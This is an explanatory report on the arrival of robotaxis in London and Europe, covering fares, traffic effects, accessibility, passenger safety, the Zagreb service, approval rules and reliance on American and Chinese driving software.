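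Before tips, driverless rides have cost more than Uber and Lyft rides in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's average fare was $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to data from the price-comparison company Obi in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. The gap had narrowed, and a 15 per cent tip would bring the average Uber ride to just over $20. But these prices suggest that a company with no driver to pay will charge what passengers are willing to pay, at least while it has few driverless competitors.

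London may have more competition, with Uber, Waymo and Freenow all preparing fleets. Some experts worry about long-term "proprietary lock-in", in which a city comes to depend on a few private companies for its transport. If many minicab drivers left the trade while fares were low, London could not quickly replace them when fares rose.

### More traffic or less

Londoners make just under two thirds of their trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. The mayor's target is 80 per cent, and he also wants traffic to fall by 10 to 15 per cent by 2041.

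The British government said in 2022 that self-driving vehicles might reduce congestion. The usual argument is that people who can always get a robotaxi will not need their own car, so a shared fleet could replace many private cars. This could free a lot of parking space but would not necessarily reduce traffic. Passengers normally share a robotaxi by using it one after another, so each still travels separately, and the car also drives empty between trips.

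If a robotaxi is empty for 40 per cent of its miles, it drives 1.67 miles for each mile it carries a passenger. The effect on traffic depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled:

| Without the robotaxi, the passenger would have | Extra traffic per mile of ride |
|---|---|
| Taken a minicab with as much empty running | None |
| Driven their own car | 0.67 miles |
| Walked, cycled or used public transport | 1.67 miles |

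On these assumptions, robotaxis would add traffic even if they replaced private cars, unless they carried an average of more than 1.67 separate parties at once. The table leaves out the time private drivers spend looking for parking, and people who give up their cars may also travel less. But people would have to change their habits considerably for robotaxis to cut traffic.

Measurements of human-driven ride-hailing in the United States support this. About a third of Henao's passengers in Denver would otherwise have walked, cycled or taken public transport, and he and Marshall estimated that ride-hailing led to about 83 per cent more driving than there would have been without it. In San Francisco, Gregory Erhardt and colleagues (2019) found that weekday traffic delays rose by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016, and estimated that they would have risen by only 22 per cent without Uber and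 Lyft. London has better public transport than Denver, so passengers in London have more opportunity to switch away from it.

Waymo and Freenow told the committee in June that their business models keep empty miles low. They have a strong incentive to do so because they earn no fares on those miles. They also said their services could add to existing transport where there is unmet demand, which would help passengers but would normally put more vehicles on the road.

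How much this would matter depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose London had 10,000 driverless cars, more than three times Waymo's American fleet in spring 2026, each driving 100 miles a day. If half of their rides replaced minicab trips, a quarter replaced private car trips, and a quarter replaced walking, cycling or public transport, they would add about 130 million miles of traffic a year, or roughly 0.6 per cent of London's total. The share of trips made on foot, by bicycle or by public transport would fall by about 0.2 percentage points.

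A fleet of that size would therefore add to London's traffic when it is supposed to fall by at least a tenth, though it would not by itself put the mayor's targets out of reach. The committee wants companies to monitor their empty miles, and others should be able to see the results. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, warned that companies should not "mark their own homework" on safety (GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*). His point applies equally well to traffic.

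### Kerbs and buses

City-wide averages understate the trouble robotaxis would cause around stations, theatres and busy shopping streets, where demand for taxis is concentrated and there are many buses.

Between trips, a driverless car can park, return to a depot or keep driving. Driving may be the cheapest option. At eight miles an hour, the car in the cost example would use about 80p of electricity in an hour, much less than an hour's parking costs in central London, and there is no driver to get tired. The Congestion Charge does little to discourage this, because the daily fee is the same however far a car drives. Charging for each mile in busy areas would work better.

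Robotaxis can also delay traffic when they stop for passengers. If one blocks a bus carrying 40 people for 30 seconds, the bus passengers lose a combined 20 minutes. Minicabs and delivery vans already block buses, so the harm depends on how many extra stops robotaxis make and whether companies keep them out of bus lanes and away from bus stops.

Thomas Ableman, the former TfL director, told the committee that such delays could cause further delays. The number of people willing to drive limits the number of minicabs, but not the number of driverless taxis. According to CILT UK, their numbers could grow unchecked and slow the buses, which could push more people into cars. Ableman also thinks there is only a short time to write clear rules, while the technology is expensive and the fleets are small.

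Ableman warns about what could happen without regulation, and the cost example suggests he is right about the incentive. Once a driverless ride costs a third as much to provide as a supervised one, companies will want many more cars.

### Disabled passengers

Wheelchair users cannot travel in the cars on trial unless they can transfer to an ordinary seat. Every London black cab must have a ramp and space for a wheelchair, and its driver has a legal duty to help. If robotaxis took enough business from black cabs to shrink the fleet further, wheelchair users could find it harder to get a taxi.

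Wheelchair users need more than a ramp, because somebody has to deploy it, secure the wheelchair and sometimes help the passenger from the front door to the car. Navi Sunnia of the campaign group Transport for All and Rebecca Posner of the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers told the committee that companies must design for disabled people from the start, with features such as automatic ramps, fixing points for mobility aids and handholds within reach. They also wanted disabled people to help design and test the services, and said TfL had so far had little contact with disability groups about them.

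Posner acknowledged that some companies consult a wide range of users, but said they had no common standard. In American cities, Waymo has sent wheelchair users an accessible vehicle with a human driver. This is better than no service, but it means the company still needs drivers for some passengers.

The benefits are clearer for many blind people. They cannot drive, and a robotaxi could let them travel whenever they like without depending on relatives or a driver. Some drivers also refuse to carry guide dogs, although this is usually illegal. RNIB, the charity for blind and partially sighted people, welcomed the government's decision to speed up the introduction of self-driving vehicles.

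A blind passenger must still find the car. A minicab driver can get out and call the passenger's name, but a driverless car can't, and it might stop across the road or beside an identical one. Waymo's app can make a car play a sound to help the passenger find it. A London service would need a similar feature and an app that works with a screen reader. Wayve's cabin touchscreen works in 64 languages, but blind passengers would need spoken information during the ride.

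A 2024 study by the transport research organisation TRL and the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers found other possible benefits, according to the London Assembly's researchers. These included door-to-door travel and, for some disabled people, feeling less of a burden than when they ask for help on public transport. The study also found that people would need immediate assistance when the technology went wrong. Someone who can easily use a driverless car when it works normally may be unable to leave it safely if it stops in the middle of a road.

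### Alone in the car

On a supervised ride, the operator can see that a passenger has collapsed, stop the car and call an ambulance. On a driverless ride, a conscious passenger can press a button to speak to remote staff, as in Waymo's cars. The staff can then contact the emergency services and tell them where the car is.

A passenger who has fainted cannot press a button for help, so the company would need cameras or other sensors to detect the problem and enough staff to respond to the alert. It would also need to decide in advance whether the car should stop and wait for an ambulance or continue to a hospital. Stopping is simpler, but it may be a poor choice if the car is two minutes from an emergency department and the ambulance is twenty minutes away.

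Assault is harder to deal with, because a remote worker can shout at an attacker but cannot physically stop one. The attacker may also be outside the car. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car would not drive at them, so they could keep her there by refusing to move. A human driver might have reversed or found another way out.

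The committee was also concerned about coercion. An exploited teenager may not speak up or press a button, especially if someone else booked the ride and is listening on the phone. TfL tests minicab drivers on safeguarding. A driver might notice that something is wrong, but remote staff who see the passenger only after an alert probably would not.

Drivers can be dangerous too, and some women may prefer a car without a stranger at the wheel. A fair comparison of cars with and without drivers would count assaults by drivers, assaults by other people, and emergencies in which a driver helped, but the London figures needed for this do not seem to exist.

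Cameras inside the car could help with all of this, but they raise privacy concerns. The companies assured the committee in June that they would delete passengers' data quickly. Victims of assault sometimes wait weeks before contacting the police, and the recording might be gone by then. TfL could reasonably require companies to keep footage securely for a fixed period and let staff view it only after an alert or a complaint.

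### A model led by public transport

In early December 2026 the London Assembly called on the mayor and TfL to research a public transport-led model for autonomous vehicles (London Assembly, *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). The call is not binding on either.

The idea had come up repeatedly during the committee's inquiry. Ableman pointed to Oslo's trials, which began in 2019, as an alternative to the commercial robotaxi model (Enfield Dispatch's *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis*). Nick Reed, the Department for Transport adviser, suggested that small autonomous vehicles could link outer London's low-density suburbs to stations, according to Open Council Network. The 80 per cent target is hardest to meet in those suburbs. Tom Bogdanowicz of the London Cycling Campaign also favoured shared shuttles there.

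A shuttle could reduce traffic, which an ordinary robotaxi probably would not do. If it carried an average of three parties while occupied and drove empty for 40 per cent of its miles, it would produce about 0.56 miles of traffic for each mile a party travelled, compared with one mile if each party drove. It would also take people to the train instead of replacing it.

But three parties have to want to go in roughly the same direction at the same time, which is least likely in the quiet suburbs where the service would be most useful. With only one party on board, the shuttle would add as much traffic as a robotaxi. TfL would also have to decide how long passengers should wait, how far the shuttle should detour to collect others, and how much public money to spend on it. The research could examine these questions, and whether an ordinary minibus with a driver could do the same job.

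## London and the slower spread of robotaxis in Europe

Zagreb, the capital of Croatia, had a paid robotaxi service almost five months before London. Verne, a Croatian company backed by the electric-car entrepreneur Mate Rimac, opened it on 8 April 2026 with ten cars and its own app. Uber customers have been able to book the cars since 19 August, according to HRT's *Uber pokreće autonomne vožnje u Europi, Zagreb prvi* (2026). This was Uber's first self-driving service in Europe, and London followed about two weeks later.

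In Zagreb, the Chinese developer Pony.ai supplies the driving system, Verne owns and runs the fleet, and Uber provides its app and customers, according to The Next Web's *Uber’s first European AV rides go live in Zagreb*. In London, Uber owns the cars itself, so it has more to lose if the service fails.

| | Zagreb | London |
|---|---|---|
| Open to paying passengers | 8 April 2026 (Verne), 19 August (Uber) | 3 September 2026 (Uber) |
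| Driving software | Pony.ai | Wayve |
| Fleet owner | Verne | Uber |
| Car | Arcfox Alpha T5, made by China's BAIC | Ford Mustang Mach-E |
| Fleet | 10 at launch | Up to 15 |
| Area | About 90 square km, including the airport | Greater London, but no airport trips |
| Fare | €1.99 at launch, in Verne's app | Same as an ordinary Uber |
| Safety operator on paid rides | Yes | Yes |

The Zagreb service has ten cars in 90 square kilometres, or about one for every nine square kilometres, compared with roughly one for every 100 in London. When it opened, it ran only from 7am to 9pm, according to Pony.ai's launch release, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026).

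The release invited the public to book from the first day, but a month later the service had 300 users and about 4,000 people on a waiting list, according to an AFP report in The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026). The operator never stepped in during AFP's ride, though the car braked suddenly when an oncoming vehicle veered into the wrong lane. Verne reported no collisions over tens of thousands of kilometres, which is too short a distance to conclude much about safety.

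By mid-October Verne had given more than 5,000 rides, according to *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje* (2026). That is about 27 a day, or fewer than three per car if Verne still had ten cars, compared with roughly 24 a day for each of Waymo's American cars. The service is commercial in that passengers pay, but at €1.99 a ride it would have earned only about €10,000 in six months. Uber and Wayve do not appear to have published a ride count for London.

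### Zagreb without the operator

On 10 September Verne and Pony.ai began test rides with nobody at the wheel, on a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters and the airport. Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (2026) reported that the rides were not commercial and that neither app offered them, and EVwire describes the passengers as invited. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, wrote that passengers book these rides through Uber, but probably confused them with the supervised service.

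Verne expects to open driverless rides to the public in 2027, according to tportal's *Verne* (2026). Zagreb must first amend its rules. Antunović (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*, that the city's proposal would not confine the cars to particular roads or districts. Zagreb is therefore further along than London, where Wayve has not begun driverless passenger rides, but ordinary customers cannot book a driverless ride in either city.

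### One approval for the car, another for the road

A carmaker in the European Union normally needs only one "type approval" for a new model. One country's authority checks the design, and the other member states accept the result. Since 2022 this route has also been open to small numbers of fully automated vehicles. Companies can register no more than 1,500 of each type across the EU per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

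In its original 2022 regulation, the European Commission said it intended to adopt rules for unlimited numbers of self-driving vehicles by July 2024. In March 2026 it began lifting the limit, but only for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres an hour, so the limit still applies to robotaxis.

The cap allows 1,500 cars of each type per year, so it does not explain why Zagreb's fleet has only around ten. Verne and Pony.ai could register 2,000 cars of a single model in two years, although Popa contrasts the cap with their goal of more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe. The cap does more harm earlier, when a carmaker decides whether to design a robotaxi at all. If development cost €150 million, the company would have to recover €100,000 from each of 1,500 cars, or €10,000 from each of 15,000.

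National permission is the more immediate obstacle. EU type approval covers how the car is built, but member states decide whether it can operate on their roads without a driver and carry paying passengers. Croatia cleared the Zagreb test rides under its own rules, which don't allow Verne to offer them in Ljubljana, less than two hours away by road. Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) reported that Verne had started permit discussions with 11 cities in the EU, Britain and the Middle East.

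Germany requires several permissions for a robotaxi service. Its 2021 law allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a qualified person supervises them remotely. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area. The company also needs a licence to carry passengers.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers vehicle authorisation, legal responsibility, passenger permits and marketing in one statute for England, Scotland and Wales. A robotaxi company still needs TfL's consent in London, but it does not have to prove to each city that its software can drive. If EU members agreed on common rules, though, one set of approvals could open a market of about 450 million people, more than six times Britain's.

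European countries have only begun to coordinate their rules for testing autonomous vehicles. On 8 June 2026, transport ministers signed a declaration, drafted by Germany, France and Luxembourg, on cross-border tests. The declaration is not binding, according to electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026). The European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026) reports 18 signatories. The signatories want to align their approval and permit procedures, and an EU programme has set aside €20 million in 2026 for the digital infrastructure, according to trans.info (2026).

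A United Nations forum may have done more on the technical side by adopting in June a regulation on approving automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation generally accept each other's approvals under it, and both Britain and EU members belong to that system. Even with a shared approval, each country would still decide whether to allow driverless taxi services.

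### Trials in the rest of Europe

Oslo's public transport authority, Ruter, has led the city's self-driving trials since 2019. It began with small shuttles on a fixed route and later tested cars that people could summon in the suburbs. Ruter then chose Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz van for the next stage. Passengers in the trials have ridden with an operator on board, and as of early December 2026 Ruter does not appear to have opened a service without one.

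Germany's trials are similar. In Hamburg, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company Moia has tested the ID. Buzz with selected passengers and a safety driver. Deutsche Bahn and the Rhine-Main transport authority began giving registered volunteers supervised rides around Darmstadt and Offenbach in 2025. Uber and the Chinese developer Momenta planned to begin tests in Munich in 2026. No German city appears to have a robotaxi service that anyone can book and that runs without a person at the wheel.

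Small driverless shuttles carried passengers in Europe before the Zagreb robotaxis did. The French company EasyMile was the first to offer a fully driverless shuttle, and its vehicles have run on public roads in Toulouse, Munich and two smaller German towns, according to Tech.eu. Popa's description of the Zagreb rides as Europe's first without a driver is therefore fair for taxis but too broad for passenger vehicles in general. A slow shuttle on a fixed route is much easier to automate than a car that must go wherever its passenger wants.

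Elsewhere in Europe, more robotaxi services are planned than running. The Next Web reported in August that China's WeRide intended to launch in Denmark and that a startup called Bliq had approval to run driverless cars in Finland. France had no robotaxi trials scheduled in June, according to AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026).

Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) nevertheless described a wave of approvals arriving faster than expected. Its examples include Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which a driver must supervise, and driverless lorries that run between Lidl warehouses. Neither is a robotaxi. The Tesla approvals also suggest that Europe is not always cautious. In April, *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), from the road safety group ETSC, complained that an EU committee could soon allow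 hands-off driving in cities on the strength of a single national approval.

### America and China

The United States and China together had about 8,000 robotaxis in more than two dozen large cities in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by AFP. The number had more than doubled in a year. By comparison, London has 15 and Zagreb started with ten.

In September 2026 Waymo was running driverless taxis in 14 American cities, with Amazon's Zoox and Tesla some way behind. Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai each run robotaxis in several Chinese cities, and Newsday reported that they were also expanding in the Gulf. Pony.ai aims to have 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. It says its latest model, the one used in Zagreb, has broken even per vehicle in two of China's biggest cities.

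The United States and China both let companies start without waiting for a comprehensive national law on self-driving vehicles. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and states decide who can run them without a driver. Some states require little, while California makes companies obtain a series of permits. In China, city governments opened test zones and gradually let companies remove the human operators.

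Germany and Britain wrote their laws first. But Germany has had its law since 2021 and still has no driverless taxis for the public, so regulation cannot fully explain Europe's slower progress. Europe also lacks companies with the money and finished software to use the permissions that exist. Alphabet, by contrast, funded Waymo for more than a decade before Waymo had much of a business.

### What delay costs

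The most serious objection to Europe's slower adoption of robotaxis is that it leads to more road deaths. Waymo's record makes this plausible in the long run, but the immediate effect is small. If Europe had 8,000 robotaxis tomorrow, each driving 100 miles a day, they would cover 292 million miles a year. At Britain's average rate, human drivers would cause one or two deaths over that distance. Even at double that rate, they would cause about three, compared with almost 20,000 road deaths a year in the EU.

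The harm from delay is greater if delay now means that robotaxis become common later. If they eventually did a tenth of the EU's driving and halved the deaths on those miles, each year of delay would mean about 1,000 more deaths. This argument depends on whether a larger fleet in 2026 would make robotaxis common sooner, and nobody has good evidence about that. It also assumes that the passengers would otherwise have gone by car, rather than by bus or train, which are already much safer.

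The economic complaint is easier to support. The MEP Pierfrancesco Maran argues that if companies test autonomous vehicles elsewhere, "that is where industrial ecosystems, expertise and jobs will ultimately be built", according to Newswav's *Robotaxis are coming to Europe*. Clément Beaune, France's high commissioner for planning, has also criticised the EU for "lagging behind". Zagreb illustrates their point, because a European company opened the continent's first robotaxi service there with Chinese cars and software.

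However, EasyMile's history suggests that permission to operate is not enough to make a driverless service viable. Faster approvals would not have given the company more passengers per shuttle. It already had driverless shuttles on public roads when it decided early in 2026 to concentrate on airports and industrial sites, where it thinks autonomy is commercially viable today.

### What waiting can teach

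Some evidence also supports a slower rollout. London can learn from San Francisco, where robotaxis stalled and blocked emergency crews, without having the same problems on its own streets. Britain's permit rules already cover both problems.

Waiting is less useful for learning about local problems. Pony.ai, for example, has to drive in Zagreb to find out how well its software handles the trams. This is an argument for small supervised services rather than none, provided the companies share what they learn.

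Protecting public transport is a better reason for Europe to be careful with robotaxis than safety is. European cities have more public transport to lose than Denver or San Francisco, where ordinary ride-hailing added traffic. Travel Tomorrow (2026) notes that companies prefer profitable city centres, while local authorities want them to serve suburbs and rural areas. Cities will find it easier to settle this conflict before the fleets grow than to take cars away from a popular service later.

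But there is little proof yet that the alternative works. Oslo and Hamburg have run pilots but no large services that have cut car traffic, and a half-empty shuttle needs a subsidy even without a driver. The University of St.Gallen's *IMO Mobileye Robotaxi Report 2026* (2026) calls for robotaxis to be introduced quickly and widely as well as sustainably, although its "European Way", as presented in the university's *Promoting the “European approach” to autonomous driving* (2026), can sometimes be mistaken for a defence of going slowly. One of the report's four authors works for Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells self-driving technology and would benefit from a fast, widespread introduction.

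The two sides are partly arguing about different delays. Keeping fleets small while cities collect evidence does Europe little harm at present and may prevent mistakes. But nobody learns anything from taking more than two extra years to write common rules for larger fleets. The EU could finish those rules without adding any robotaxis, and cities could still decide how many they wanted.

### Whose technology?

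*The robotaxi has arrived in Europe… if you live in Zagreb* (newmobility.news, 2026) warned in May that "the underlying tech is Chinese". Waymo would bring American technology to London, and Baidu would bring more Chinese technology. Uber, which sells the rides in both London and Zagreb, is American too.

One worry is that foreign governments could obtain the footage that robotaxis record as they drive around a city. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and American authorities can demand data that American companies store abroad. A second worry is that whoever controls the software updates could disable a fleet. There appears to be no public evidence that Pony.ai has misused data or interfered with cars in Zagreb, but a city that came to depend on thousands of such cars would have to trust that neither would happen.

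The United States considers Chinese driving software too risky and bans the sale of connected cars that use it from the 2027 model year. This gives Chinese developers another reason to look to Europe. The EU does not appear to have an equivalent ban in force. The European Commission (2026) instead promotes self-driving in cities as part of its plans for technological sovereignty, which include European chips, cloud services and AI.

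Funding has not been enough to produce a European supplier. In October, Verne said it was ready to repay €89.7 million it had received from Croatia's EU-funded recovery plan if necessary, according to tportal. The company has designed its own two-seat robotaxi, but its passengers still ride in converted Arcfox cars.

This is why people in industry and government present Wayve, which developed its software in Britain, as a European answer. Investors such as Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis could license the software and would not have to give an American or Chinese rival control of the whole car.

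The label needs some qualification because much of Wayve's money comes from American and Japanese investors, its London cars are Fords, and a similar test car had an Nvidia-based computer. Britain is also outside the EU, so the EU has less control over a company in London than it would over one in Paris.

Control of the software matters more than foreign shareholding. Wayve's engineers can retrain its system for another car or app, and British ministers can block a foreign takeover on national security grounds. If Verne's partnership with Pony.ai broke down, Verne could not retrain Pony.ai's system and would have to find another developer and probably seek approval again. Wayve would find it harder to replace Nvidia's chips than to replace Uber. Volkswagen similarly relies on a supplier, Mobileye, for the self-driving system in its German-built vans.
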